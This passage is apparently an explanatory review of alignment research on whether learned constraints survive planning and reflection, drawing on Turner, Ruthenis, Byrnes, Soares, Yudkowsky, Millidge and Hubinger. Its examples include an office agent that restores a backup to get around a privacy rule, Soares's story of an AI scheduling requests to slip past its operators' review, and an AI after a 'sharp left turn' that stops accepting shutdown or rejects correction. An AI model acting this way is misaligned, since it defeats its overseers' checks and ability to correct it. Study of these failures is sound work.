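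In a post in the series by Pope and colleagues, Turner advises against designing "agents which exploit adversarial inputs". He distinguishes wanting something from wanting a high evaluation of it. If the office agent wants its privacy checker to give its plans a high score, it succeeds by fooling the checker, but fooling the checker gains it nothing if it wants the records to stay private. On Turner's view, an agent that values the thing itself has no motive to search for the checker's mistakes, so its constraints don't have to withstand a deliberate attack by its own planner.

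Ruthenis regards shard theory as a good description of young agents, including most people. In a mature agent, he thinks, the planner sets its own goals, having learned what the heuristics usually favour. His example is someone who feels sick and dislikes the thought of eating, but orders a cake for next week because they know they will want it then. Their plan serves a desire that isn't currently active. Ruthenis suggests that a "meta-ish shard" does this kind of planning and gradually becomes responsible for all of it, though he isn't sure how it works or why it appears.

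If the planner is itself a kind of shard, the two sides are much closer than they seem. Both expect learned influences to control planning, and they disagree about whether one influence comes to dominate the rest.

### Heuristics that act on reasoning

Some heuristics shape how an agent thinks and affect its actions only indirectly. The office agent might learn to consider whose data a plan touches before filling in the details, or to stop and ask its manager when two rules conflict. Simplicity and conservatism, which *Value systematization* calls "meta-values" because they govern how an agent revises its other values, also fit this description. An agent with a strong habit of conservatism would stop merging its rules early, even if a neater set of goals were available.

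A heuristic that also penalises plans for how to think could stop the planner from finding plans that avoid triggering the constraint. A commenter suggested this in a discussion of a story by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), about an AI that has learned in training to shut down deceptive thoughts. The commenter imagined an AI that would also treat the plan "Work out how to get the benefits of deception without technically deceiving anyone" as deceptive. Such an AI wouldn't search for loopholes, though it might still find one by accident.

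The commenter also saw how this could fail. A capable agent often restates a problem in a new form and solves it there, and its test for deception might not work on the new form, even if the agent never tried to evade the test. The commenter hoped that, if training began early and was done carefully, an AI could learn a more reliable test that translates each plan back into ordinary terms and examines it from several angles.

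Heuristics that act on reasoning also have the advantage of being active when the agent reconsiders its values. Suppose the folder constraint has a strength of 8 when the agent is about to open a private folder and 0 when it is thinking about its rules in general, while the agent's drive to finish tasks has a strength of 3 in both situations. The constraint easily outweighs the drive when the agent is about to open the folder. But when the agent considers whether to keep the rule, only the drive affects its answer.

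A commenter on Soares's critique of shard theory expected an agent that thinks its values through to mostly keep the one or few influences most closely involved in that reflection, such as a drive to do science or to gain power, rather than weighting every influence by its strength. The commenter thought safety training would produce something more like the urge to eat ice cream on seeing it. People can have that urge without believing that eating ice cream is morally important, and they plan around it. Turner partly agrees. He says that an influence that conflicts with others must be active broadly, and during reflection, to survive.

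Another commenter suggested treating reflection as one more situation to train in. Developers could prompt the agent to think about its own values and reward it for reaching the intended conclusion. This follows naturally from shard theory, but the reward would depend on what the agent reported, and an agent can learn to report a conclusion that doesn't affect its behaviour.

Ruthenis himself grants that some people keep a moral rule however good the argument against it, so his view allows some constraints to survive in this way. An office agent with that attitude to the folder rule could understand the case for an exception, miss the five o'clock deadline anyway, and accept this as a consequence of following the rule.

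### Trained aversions and endorsed constraints

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on how the human brain learns, thought that the AI in Soares's story was doomed because it used all its intelligence to pursue its research goal and avoided deception only by reflex. Byrnes asked what would happen if the AI also had a strong, explicit desire to act with integrity, and endorsed that desire when it thought about it. Its planning ability would then serve both aims. The AI might check its plans for ways they could mislead its supervisor, and try to explain itself more clearly.

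A trained aversion makes certain thoughts or actions unattractive when they occur, whereas an endorsed constraint is something the agent plans to uphold. Byrnes illustrates the difference with ice cream. Nearly everyone finds it rewarding, but some people wholly approve of their desire for it, while others see it as an urge they have to fight. Rewarding an AI for honesty therefore doesn't guarantee that it will approve of being honest.

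As the auditor's deadline approached, an office agent with only an aversion to opening private folders would treat the aversion as an obstacle and might use the search tool to get around it. If the agent endorsed the constraint, it would ask early for someone to release the figures and might warn the company that the search tool exposes private files.

The desires Byrnes describes are partly about the agent's own conduct. An agent that cared only about the total number of leaks would leak one record if that prevented ten other leaks. An agent that also wants to be trustworthy in what it does now has a reason to refuse, because leaking the record would still be untrustworthy. Such a preference can therefore block plans that do harm on the way to a good result.

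One participant in the discussion doubted that training would produce such a constraint. They argued that an AI that noticed its own flinches would see them as obstacles to its goals, and would probably try to get around them before it came to value what they protected. Byrnes replied that the conflict is symmetrical. Honesty and the drive to invent new technology interfere with each other, and either could lose, depending on which is stronger or came first.

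To show that two desires can coexist, Byrnes gave the example of an agent with the utility function

*U* = log *A* + log *B*,

where *A* and *B* are the amounts it achieves of two things it wants. Suppose it has 10 hours and each hour yields one unit of either. It does best by spending 5 hours on each, which gives *U* = log 25, while a split of 9 and 1 gives only log 9. Now suppose the agent could delete its desire for *B*. Its later self would spend all 10 hours on *A*, so *B* would fall to zero and log *B* would fall without limit. Judged by the utility function it has now, that is the worst possible result, so it keeps the desire.

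The balance depends largely on the logarithm. If the agent added *A* and *B* instead, it would put every hour into whichever was easier to produce. The example shows that a stable balance is possible, which is all Byrnes claimed, but a constraint needs the right form as well as enough strength.

The participant then pointed out that training is unlikely to treat the two desires alike. Developers can reward progress towards an invention directly. To discourage deception, they would probably penalise a list of suspicious thoughts or actions, which would give the AI a goal of inventing something and a collection of reflexes against deception. Byrnes found it plausible that rewards produce desires the AI endorses more readily than punishments do. If deception is unpleasant to think about, so is checking whether a plan is deceptive, and the AI may learn not to check, much as a person who hates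 being wrong avoids looking for their own mistakes.

So penalising the office agent for leaks might teach it not to look for them. Byrnes suggested rewarding the AI for acting well instead. The company could reward the agent for spotting and reporting risks to private records, so that it became good at protecting them and sought out chances to do so. This still wouldn't separate being honest from looking honest because, as Byrnes noted, a penalty for deceiving is by default also a penalty for getting caught.

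Another participant argued that timing is also a problem, because an AI can't endorse a goal stably until it understands its situation and can reason coherently about itself, and by then it may already be dangerous. Byrnes thought that developers could contain a less sophisticated "toddler AGI" fairly easily, and that ordinary aversions might keep its behaviour acceptable until it could form endorsed desires. The participant expected trouble as soon as the AI could reflect on those aversions and notice where they led. Byrnes hoped for a better method than simple rewards and penalties, which he didn't defend as a good plan. Such a method might find the AI's concept of itself inside the network and directly change the AI's attitudes to its own desires, but he hadn't worked out how to do this.

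An endorsed constraint can also be wrong, and the planner's effort makes a slightly mistaken constraint more robust, as it does a good one. Someone else in the discussion was more worried by an AI that endorsed being helpful, because if its developers told it to stop, it might say it had considered their objection and disagreed. Byrnes agreed that any endorsed desire carries this risk unless it includes a desire to accept correction.

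### Whether an agent protects what it cares about

Turner has a more general reason to expect values to last. He proposed training an AI on a series of tasks, from walking to a diamond to solving hard mazes, with a diamond and a reward at the end of each. If the AI came to choose actions mainly by whether they led to more diamonds, it would judge changes to itself the same way. It would predict that it would make fewer diamonds if it stopped caring about them, so it would reject any plan that led to that change.

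Soares replied in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He doubted that training would produce a clean concern for diamonds, since the AI might equally come to value glittering things or being near a diamond. He also argued that training it to think would give it other goals, such as understanding the world. His main objection was that the outcome of reflection depends heavily on how an agent resolves its internal conflicts.

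Soares gave an example from human morality. Most people probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but a person can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care about distant people as much as those in front of them, or that their reluctance to kill at close range was only squeamishness. Either conclusion would resolve the inconsistency. Soares added that people don't always side with their strongest feeling. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet on reflection side with the unease.

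Turner thought this last case was understandable, because the enjoyment directly conflicts with kindness and other values that are active when the person reflects. Most of an AI's goals would compete only for resources, and he expected the AI to compromise between them. An AI that wanted both diamonds and staples could make each from the comets that suited it best. He still took Soares's worry seriously, and his own argument applies only if the concern for diamonds is strong by the time the AI settles its values.

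Turner's argument has another gap, because an agent can reject a change only if it recognises the change as a loss. Deleting the training examples about private folders is easy to recognise as a loss, so an office agent that cared about the folder rule would refuse to do it. But a merger of the kind Ruthenis describes looks to the agent like a discovery about what it valued all along. The man who decides that he loved expensive cars for their status doesn't feel that he has stopped caring about anything, so he has no reason to resist.

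Shard theory doesn't explain this stage well enough. One critic complained that it starts with simple reflexes and ends with influences that bargain like rational agents, leaving "a big hole in the middle". Its defenders partly answer this by pointing out that someone who values time with their family wouldn't spend years away from them working out an exact formula for how much that time is worth. Similarly, an AI with many values needn't compress them into one formula, and it could copy itself if it wanted a successor it could trust. Ruthenis agrees that the compression would be hard for a young agent, but thinks a superintelligence would find it trivial and would do it if it made the agent more effective.

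The two sides also set different standards for success. Soares wanted an AI that definitely optimises for one chosen thing, and he didn't count an AI that makes a decent amount of diamond while spending most of its resources elsewhere as a success. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that safety requires less. In his view, an AI can have motives quite unlike a person's, and values that people wouldn't want a superintelligence to pursue without limit, so long as it reliably refuses to go rogue in the situations it actually faces.

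By Carlsmith's standard, the office agent could have a strange notion of privacy and still be safe, as long as it kept refusing to leak records when it had the chance. This lower standard makes the missing-thumb problem less serious, because a gap matters only if the agent meets a situation that exposes it. But a more capable agent has more options, and some of them may expose a gap.

### Where the predictions differ

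Many failures fit both accounts. For example, the agent might open the folder marked *confidentiel* because its constraint responds only to English. Under both accounts, an important enough task can also outweigh a constraint. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter would have to keep the task's importance fixed and make sure the agent recognises that its plan breaks the rule.

| Change in the office agent's situation | If heuristics keep control | If the planner replaces them |
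|---|---|---|
| It learns that a private folder holds only sales figures, which the rule was never meant to protect | The rule still counts against opening the folder | The rule loses most of its force, and the agent opens the folder |
| It has more time to think about the same folder | It breaks the rule no more often, and perhaps less, as thinking brings the rule to mind | It breaks the rule more often, as it works out what the rule is for |
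| It can delete the training examples that taught it the rule | It leaves them alone, because it predicts that it would later open private folders | It deletes them if the rule gets in the way of the purpose it has inferred |
| Its developers replace it with a better planner that has had the same training on rules | The better planner also finds better ways to keep the rule | The better planner finds more cases where the rule doesn't serve its purpose |

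The predictions in the left-hand column assume that the constraint is active while the agent plans and reflects. If it is only a reflex triggered by opening a folder, shard theory also allows that other influences could lead the agent to plan around it or remove it. An experimenter would therefore need to compare an agent that had only lost points for opening private folders with one that had also earned points for protecting records and for reasoning about why they matter. Shard theory predicts that the second agent will keep the rule as its planning improves. On Ruthenis's account, the extra training would mainly help the agent infer a purpose, and it would then break the rule wherever following it conflicted with that purpose.

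## Why constraints may carry over less well than capabilities

Under both Ruthenis's model and shard theory, a constraint can fail in a novel situation. The failure is most dangerous when the agent stays skilful and loses only the constraint, as in goal misgeneralisation.

Researchers have given three reasons to expect constraints to carry over less well than capabilities. First, a constraint responds only to the kinds of plan that triggered it in training. Second, an agent gets corrective feedback from the world when its beliefs are mistaken or its plans fail, but not when its values are mistaken. Third, the same training cases are consistent with many different constraints but with far fewer ways of being capable. Any one of these reasons could be true without the others, and each suggests a different remedy.

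### Plans that a constraint does not recognise

*Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023) describes a hypothetical AI, mentioned in the previous section, that has learned to shut down deceptive thoughts. The AI is designing a microscopic machine and sends lists of experiments to a laboratory. It notices that long lists bring long delays, which occur because its human operators read the lists before approving them. Its training stops it from thinking about how to avoid this review, but it can still think about delays, and it has a general habit of investigating whatever slows its work.

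When the investigation keeps stalling, the AI falls back on another general habit, restating a hard problem in abstract form and solving it there. It turns the situation into a graph, a set of points joined by weighted links, as it has often done for strategy games. Some of the points stand for the operators, and the weights reflect how carefully each of them checks. A brute-force search of the graph produces a schedule that gets around these checks by waiting for a particular weekday and sending a dozen or so small requests before the long one. The mechanism that blocks deception is not triggered, because training never required it to work on graphs.

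Each habit in the story is useful and harmless by itself, so developers can't train it away without making the AI much less capable. Extending the mechanism that blocks deception to cover graphs might make the AI worse at strategy games. Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect a real AI to think this way, but he claims that any set of habits capable of solving hard problems will also combine in ways that its developers didn't foresee. In a simpler version, the AI decides that a task is too hard for it and writes another AI to do the work, without copying over the mechanism that blocks deception.

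Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, commenting on a draft, asked why the AI would use a graph when it could probably find a far more mundane workaround. Soares thought this was a fair question. If Xu is right, this may help developers, because mundane workarounds should appear early, in systems too weak to do much damage with them.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern, which Yudkowsky identified. Suppose a planner's best option is *X*, and its developers add a penalty *P* to rule *X* out. The planner may well then choose *X*′, the most similar option that *P* doesn't cover, because whatever made *X* attractive often makes *X*′ attractive too.

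In the article's main example, an AI whose goal is to make people happy plans to give them heroin. Its programmers add a 100-point penalty for that, and the AI turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalise giving people any psychoactive drug by force, and it thinks of paying humans to administer heroin, and later of advertising heroin. After some of these patches, the AI goes back to helping landladies take out the rubbish, and the problem seems to be solved. When the AI becomes a little more intelligent, it thinks of new options and the problem returns.

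The pattern depends on three conditions. The AI must be searching for ways to achieve something, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbouring options, and the developers must be unable to specify exactly what they want. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition, because a programmer who bans the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none of them serves the same purpose. A programmer can't check every alternative this way in an office with a file server, backups, email and a search tool.

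One commenter objected that no reasonable developer would build an AI to maximise a goal and then add a list of bans, because that design is obviously hopeless. Yudkowsky replied that other designs would probably end up maximising something too. The objection is partly right about the happiness example, since nobody trains a language model by writing penalties into a formula. But the office agent lost points for particular acts that someone had noticed, which is similar enough to adding bans for the pattern to apply.

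The problem has also occurred in practice. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* described Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. Eurisko found that warships could serve as the compulsory fuel tenders and then swap places with damaged ships at the front. The tournament's directors changed the rules for 1982 to slow the swapping. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one of these, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet down.

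### How an unfamiliar plan wins

Suppose the office agent is comparing three ways to get the accounts to the auditor:

- Plan A is to open the private folder and copy the figures.
- Plan B is to ask a colleague to release the figures, which complies with the rule but may take until the next morning.
- Plan C is to restore last night's backup of the file server to a temporary disk and read the figures there. This exposes the same private records, but nothing like it came up in training.

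The constraint takes 20 points off a plan's score when it detects a violation, so the plan's expected score is its value minus 20 times the chance of detection.

| Plan | Value | Chance of recognition | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open the folder | 10 | 0.95 | 19 | −9 |
| B: ask a colleague | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C: restore the backup | 9 | 0.05 | 1 | 8 |

The constraint rules out plan A, but the agent then chooses plan C, an unfamiliar violation, instead of a compliant plan.

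The company could try a heavier penalty. Plan C is worth 3 points more than plan B before any penalty, and the constraint recognises it 5 per cent of the time, so any penalty above 60 would make it score lower than plan B. But if the constraint recognised plan C only 1 per cent of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 300. Heavier penalties also increase the effect of false alarms. If the constraint wrongly reacts to plan B 2 per cent of the time, a penalty of 300 lowers that plan's score by 6 points on average. Its expected score is then zero, the same as if the agent stayed idle.

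Even this assumes that the agent must rely on the average score. Each time, the constraint either detects plan C or doesn't, so the plan scores −11 one time in twenty and 9 the rest of the time. If a reviewer applies the penalty afterwards, the agent can't know in advance which score it will get. But if the constraint is part of the agent's own scoring, the planner has the score before the agent acts. It will choose plan C whenever the score is 9, however large the penalty for detection is.

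### What more searching does

An agent that considers more plans gives the constraint more chances to fail. Suppose the constraint misses 1 violating plan in 100 and each miss is independent of the others. The chance that it recognises all of *n* violating plans is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The chance of finding a gap in the constraint is 9.6 per cent for 10 plans, 63 per cent for 100, and over 99.9 per cent for 1,000. The constraint is equally accurate in all three cases. A developer who tested it on an agent that considers 10 plans at a time would find it fairly reliable, and could then attach it to a better planner that almost always finds a gap.

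Independence is a strong assumption. A thousand plans might include hundreds of small variations on opening the same folder, and a constraint that detects one will probably detect the rest. If the plans fall into 20 families, and the constraint either detects a whole family or misses all of it, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. If all 1,000 plans belong to one family, the chance stays at 1 per cent however long the agent searches. A miss does harm only if the missed plan scores higher than the best compliant one. A planner that stops at the first good enough plan, as Ruthenis says planners often do, may never reach the plan that the constraint would have missed.

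But a good planner uses the scores of plans it has already tried to choose what to try next, so penalties steer it away from the kinds of plan the constraint detects and towards the kinds it misses. This could push the chance of a miss above the figures for independent plans.

A second check helps if it has different weaknesses. If two independent checks each miss 1 plan in 100, only 1 plan in 10,000 will get past both, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 plans does so is about 9.5 per cent. Two checks trained on the same cases would probably miss many of the same plans, so adding the second would help much less.

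Arbital recommends that the agent choose only from kinds of plan its developers have approved, instead of from every plan they haven't banned. The office agent would then reject plan C because nobody had approved restoring backups. It would also reject many harmless plans for the same reason, so the company would lose some of the benefit of a capable planner.

### The world corrects beliefs but not values

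Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that reality "hits back" when an AI has a wrong belief, because its predictions fail, but that nothing similar happens when its values are slightly wrong. This argument would apply even to a constraint that caught every plan it was meant to catch.

Suppose the office agent believes that the auditor's website accepts files of any size. The upload fails, so the agent learns that it was wrong and splits the file. Now suppose it opens the folder marked *confidentiel*, a label that doesn't trigger its constraint. It finds the figures and sends the report on time. Nothing shows the agent that it did anything wrong, and if it learns anything from the experience, it learns that opening such folders works.

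*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), written at the AI company Goodfire, develops this argument with two examples. In the first, a quirk of the training data has taught a model that the answers to logarithm problems almost always begin with 2. The model later uses such an answer in a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm, and the program works badly. The model traces the error, recalculates, and ignores its bias about the first digit. Nobody had to tell it that the bias was wrong, because the bias interfered with its task.

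In the second example, training meant to make a model value niceness has also taught it to want people to be psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice this desire but can judge it only by its other desires. It might drop the desire for dependence, drop niceness, or merge the two into something new. It has no equivalent of a failed program to show which of these its developers would prefer.

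The asymmetry between capabilities and constraints is a matter of degree. The company is part of the world too, so if a leak of personal details brings complaints, the agent will hear about it. The agent also gets quick feedback on a constraint when breaking it spoils its own work, and slow feedback on some beliefs, such as whether a five-year business plan is sound. But a failed upload corrects the agent even if nobody is paying attention, whereas someone has to discover a leak, trace it to the agent and then correct the agent.

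An agent could also want its developers to correct it. The office agent might ask its manager what the company would think of opening *confidentiel*, much as it checks a file size. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* accepts that this desire would solve the problem, but points out that developers first have to instil it cleanly enough for it to dominate the AI's decisions.

Turner, replying to Yudkowsky on his own website TurnTrout, denies that alignment has any special tendency not to generalise. If developers think their AI cares about bananas and it turns out to care about fruit, he argues, training gave it a different value from the one they wanted. As with diamonds, he expects an AI that valued bananas to protect that value, which explains how the value could last without correction from the world. But by the same argument, an AI that valued fruit would protect that value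 too, so a constraint that was slightly wrong from the beginning would stay slightly wrong.

### How many constraints fit the same cases

Training cannot easily avoid this by getting the constraint right at the start, because the training cases usually fit more than one constraint. Yudkowsky argues that questions about how the world works have something like a single set of answers, and that almost any training pushes a system towards it. He sees no similar limit on what a system might pursue.

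Suppose every folder that lost the office agent points in training had four features: "private" in its name, a padlock icon, an owner in the personnel department, and personal details inside. No other folder in training had any of these. The constraint might respond to any one of the features, or to any combination of them occurring together, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible constraints, all of which would have worked perfectly in training.

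The *confidentiel* folder has every feature except the word "private", so only the 2³ − 1 = 7 constraints that don't require the word respond to it. Suppose someone then leaves a file of medical records in a shared folder with an ordinary name, no padlock and an owner in sales. Only one of the 15 constraints responds, the one that depends on personal details alone, and it is the one the company wanted. These counts aren't probabilities, because gradient descent doesn't choose among the 15 at random, but the company can't tell from the training record which constraint it has.

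Training narrows down skills much more tightly than constraints. Many tasks involve adding up figures, and a method that adds wrongly will fail in some of them. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* calls general capability a broad target, because nearly any training improves it. If developers accidentally trained a model on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data, the model would know less about the weather than they had hoped, but it could still become smarter. A similar mistake in the data meant to teach values would teach the wrong values.

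An agent can also learn a skill from the wrong cue, as the model with the odd belief about logarithms did when it learned a shortcut that fitted its training. That model could recover because its later work exposed the error. The third reason therefore partly depends on the second, since an agent is more likely to discover a mistake in a skill than in a constraint.

A preference for simple rules might help an agent learn the right constraint in training. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. The robot might then infer from what the bans have in common that it shouldn't break any vases. One commenter observed that a child whose grandfather shouts about a broken white vase doesn't assume that it's fine to break everything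 else in the shop. Another thought that neural networks might generalise in the same way, because a rule about vases is simpler than a rule about white vases.

Another commenter agreed about the vases but warned that the argument "fails terribly" when the unwanted rule is the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be that they come from the button. For the office agent, "avoid flags" may likewise be an unwanted rule that is simpler than the intended one.

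Training may even favour the wrong constraint. An agent that cared about confidentiality would sometimes spend effort protecting records that no reviewer was checking, and this would earn it no reward. An agent that cared only about avoiding flags would skip this work and score slightly higher. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* predicts that this will be common, because raters reward agreeableness as well as sincerity, and a model with the intended values won't take every opportunity to gain points. It also predicts that the problem will worsen as training tasks become longer and give the AI more freedom, because developers will find it harder to predict which behaviour will score best.

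More varied training cases are the natural remedy. If some private folders in training had no padlock and others had French names, several of the 15 constraints would fail and gradient descent would remove them. A commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment* suspected that developers train on too few examples of ethical behaviour in complex situations, and that the examples are too alike. They thought more variety should help but weren't sure how much. But varied cases can't separate "protect personal details" from "avoid flags" unless some of them reward the agent for protecting records that its reviewers would otherwise have missed.

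### The sharp left turn

These arguments underlie Soares's well-known prediction, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), that capabilities will generalise further than alignment once they begin to generalise really well. He expects that a developer will eventually train an AI that can master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them. He calls this transition the "sharp left turn", and expects the AI's good behaviour to prove shallow just as its abilities improve sharply.

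His explanation is that good reasoning acts as an attractor. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, so a system that starts to learn them tends to learn more. These lessons don't determine which goals the system pursues, and nothing comparable pulls it towards the goals its developers intended.

Soares imagines a company that has trained an AI to let certain people shut it down and to avoid convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. Both lessons work well in training. After the turn, the AI still avoids wishful thinking, because accurate beliefs help it with whatever it is doing, but it no longer accepts shutdown, because staying switched on helps it too. The general prediction is that new abilities will support some trained habits and work against others. The office agent should keep its habit of checking totals but may lose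 its habit of leaving useful folders closed.

The forecast also predicts a sudden leap in ability, but the three reasons don't depend on one. A constraint can miss an unfamiliar plan even when the agent improves by a small step. Like Ruthenis's threshold, the leap mainly affects how much warning developers get, because a sudden gain could make many constraints fail together. Soares bases much of his confidence on an analogy with human evolution, which Pope rejects.

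Soares also expects AI systems to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, but he says this won't reassure him, because knowing the right answer is different from acting on it. He admits that people have already seen most of the early evidence he expects, so those who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could an AI passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't specify the thresholds.

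### The case that values carry over further

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the opposite. Developers often train language models from human feedback using two models, one that produces answers and a reward model that scores them. Millidge was responding to a conjecture, in a paper on this kind of training, that the reward model usually generalises better than the model it trains.

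Millidge thinks a general reason for this is that judging is easier than doing. Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. Reward models also tend to be easy to make, and are often just a small addition to a large model that has already learned about the world. The large model was trained on a vast amount of human discussion of right and wrong, so it learns what people value with almost no extra training.

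If this is right, it weakens the first and third reasons considerably. In Ruthenis's argument, the agent learns its reflex about the word "private" before it has any concept of confidentiality. But a language model usually learns what confidentiality is, in French as well as English, before anyone penalises it for opening a folder. Training can then attach the constraint to that concept, so the constraint will apply to *confidentiel* even without French examples. It might even apply to the backup, since a model that understands confidentiality can work out that restoring the files exposes them.

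Millidge also points out that an agent can handle uncertainty about values cautiously, by assuming that a plan is bad if it can't tell whether the plan is good. Suppose the office agent takes 5 points off any plan unlike those it has seen before. The expected score of plan C falls from 8 to 3, so the agent chooses plan B, which scores 6. This works even when the constraint fails to detect the violation, provided the agent can tell that the plan is unfamiliar. As with approved lists, the agent will turn down some good new ideas.

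However, most of his evidence is about whether a model can judge a plan, and Soares had already granted that models would be good at this. For the constraint to hold, the judgement must also affect what the agent does. A model could say, if asked, that restoring the backup would expose private records, but still restore it because it didn't consider this while planning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an early negative result. The effect of training a model on aligned rather than misaligned documents faded as the tests became less similar to the training material.

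Millidge adds the caveat that a reward model can have errors, which a more powerful model will find if it optimises directly against the reward model's scores. This is the search problem again. A judge that is right 99 times in 100 works very well on plans that arrive at random, but poorly when a planner keeps trying plans until one passes. A constraint therefore has to withstand the plans that the search selects, which are the ones it is most likely to misjudge, even though judging may well be easier than doing.

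### How much the agent learns without supervision

Byrnes (2025) reviews the debate in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* and concludes that the two sides assume different amounts of supervision. Millidge's claim is plausible when people keep guiding the AI, and Soares's when the AI learns by itself for a long time.

Byrnes uses "learning by itself" to mean generating ideas, selecting the ones that make sense, and building further ideas on those, which goes beyond practising. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would learn this way and come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in. An AI that could do this in any field would create its own novel situations, because it would keep discovering options that its training never covered, and each discovery would lead to more.

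The AI's abilities would keep up as its options grew, because it would keep getting feedback from the world on which ideas were true and which plans worked. Byrnes finds no equally reliable source of feedback on whether the new options are good or bad. But he also sees how people might supply it, since they can have firm preferences about things that nobody knows how to do. Byrnes, for example, opposes making a super-plague even though he couldn't make one. An AI that learned such preferences would have guidance on options well beyond its current abilities, and it could ask people when it was unsure.

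Whether the office agent's constraint comes to cover restoring a backup might depend on how closely the agent is supervised. Under close supervision, the agent describes the idea when it first thinks of it, its manager objects, and the constraint now covers backups. Without supervision, it saves the method in its notes and builds on it. If it invents 200 methods a week and the company can review 20, nine out of ten go unreviewed, and later methods build on those. Review also works only if the manager can tell from the agent's description what the method does.

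Byrnes considers several grounds for optimism but has doubts about each, and he leans towards pessimism. People might stay involved at every step, as they mostly did with the models of early 2025, but he expects developers to build systems that no longer need them. An AI might apply its inventiveness only to its assigned task and never to rethinking its own desires. He regards this as neither safe by default nor doomed. Developers might also build the right motivation in directly, using tools for inspecting and adjusting what the AI has learned. But that motivation would have to survive an unlimited series of new ideas and ways of seeing the world, and he knows of no precedent for that.

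One commenter was more hopeful because developers give language models a far more detailed picture of human values than evolution gave people, and because each generation of models is only somewhat more capable than the last. Developers could therefore find what was missing and add it before the next generation. Byrnes replied that models had improved because people kept giving them more data and better training. The transition he feared, to open-ended learning without that help, hadn't started, so he thought the good behaviour of existing models couldn't settle the matter. The commenter agreed that such learning was frightening, but said they would be surprised by a left turn without warning if progress was continuous.

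## Which training procedures produce internal planners

An internal planner can override an agent's constraints only if training has produced such a planner, and not every kind of training does. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had no clear example of a learned internal optimiser, so they reasoned from theory about which tasks and networks would favour one. Researchers have since found planning inside several trained networks. The clearest case is a small network that plays a puzzle game, while the evidence from language models is weaker and partly disputed.

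### What favours a planner

An agent performs well only if something rules out the many bad ways of acting. Gradient descent can do this during training by tuning heuristics, or the agent can do it while it runs by searching. Hubinger and colleagues measure this narrowing in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options, so ten bits would narrow 1,024 options to one.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests that training on varied tasks shifts the work of optimisation from the training process to the agent. Training would otherwise have to find heuristics that suit every situation the agent will meet, while a planner can work out what to do in each situation as it arises. A bias towards compact solutions has the same effect, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of stored responses. Training that involves people may also produce planners, since a network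 that has to predict people who plan could learn how to plan and then use that ability for its own choices.

Search takes time, so training is more likely to produce a planner if the agent can do more computation before it acts. Memory helps because the agent can save intermediate results and continue a calculation over several steps. A penalty on computing time discourages search, since it favours working out good responses in advance. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this argument by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, adds that a search procedure written by engineers could reduce the need for a learned one.

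Gradient descent may not find a planner even where one would score best, because a partial search procedure may score no better than none at all. Hubinger and colleagues expect planners to be easier to find in large networks and in networks that can run a wide range of computations.

### Dividing effort between heuristics and search

Hubinger and colleagues express the effect of variety in a formula. Suppose an agent will face *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different way of acting. Gradient descent has *P* bits of effort to spend. Building a planner that can do *x* bits of search in any situation costs *f*(*x*) of them, and the remainder goes into heuristics, divided equally among the *N* situations. Training then favours the value of *x* that maximises

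(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*,

where *f*(*x*) can't exceed *P*. The first term is the tuning that each situation receives, and the second is the search that the agent does for itself. The search isn't divided by *N*, because the agent can apply all of it to whichever situation it is in.

The paper doesn't specify *f*. Suppose *P* is 100 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², so that each extra bit of search requires more optimisation power than the one before. The total is then highest when 1 − 2*x*/*N* = 0, so *x* = *N*/2.

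| Kinds of situation (*N*) | Search by the planner (*x*) | Cost of the planner (*x*²) | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total with heuristics alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With two kinds of situation, the planner adds almost nothing. With 20, it uses the whole effort budget and doubles the total. Above 20, *x* stays at 10 because no effort remains.

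Tuning per situation falls from 49.5 bits to zero. If each constraint is a heuristic that applies in one kind of situation, like the office agent's folder rule, then the conditions that favour a planner also leave less tuning for each constraint. A constraint that applied in every situation would be affected less, because it would need tuning only once.

The formula assumes that gradient descent can build any amount of search. Suppose instead that the first 30 bits produce no search, so that *f*(*x*) = 30 + *x*² for any planner and 0 for none. With 10 kinds of situation, the best planner now gives a total of 9.5 bits, less than the 10 from heuristics alone. With 11 kinds, it gives slightly more than heuristics do, and the best value of *x* jumps from 0 to 5.5. A small increase in variety could therefore suddenly make a fairly strong planner worthwhile. But gradient descent would have to use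 30 bits before the score improved, so it might never build the planner, even with 20 kinds of situation.

Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model. It shows why variety should matter, but nobody knows *N* or *f* for a real agent.

### How the predictions apply to present methods

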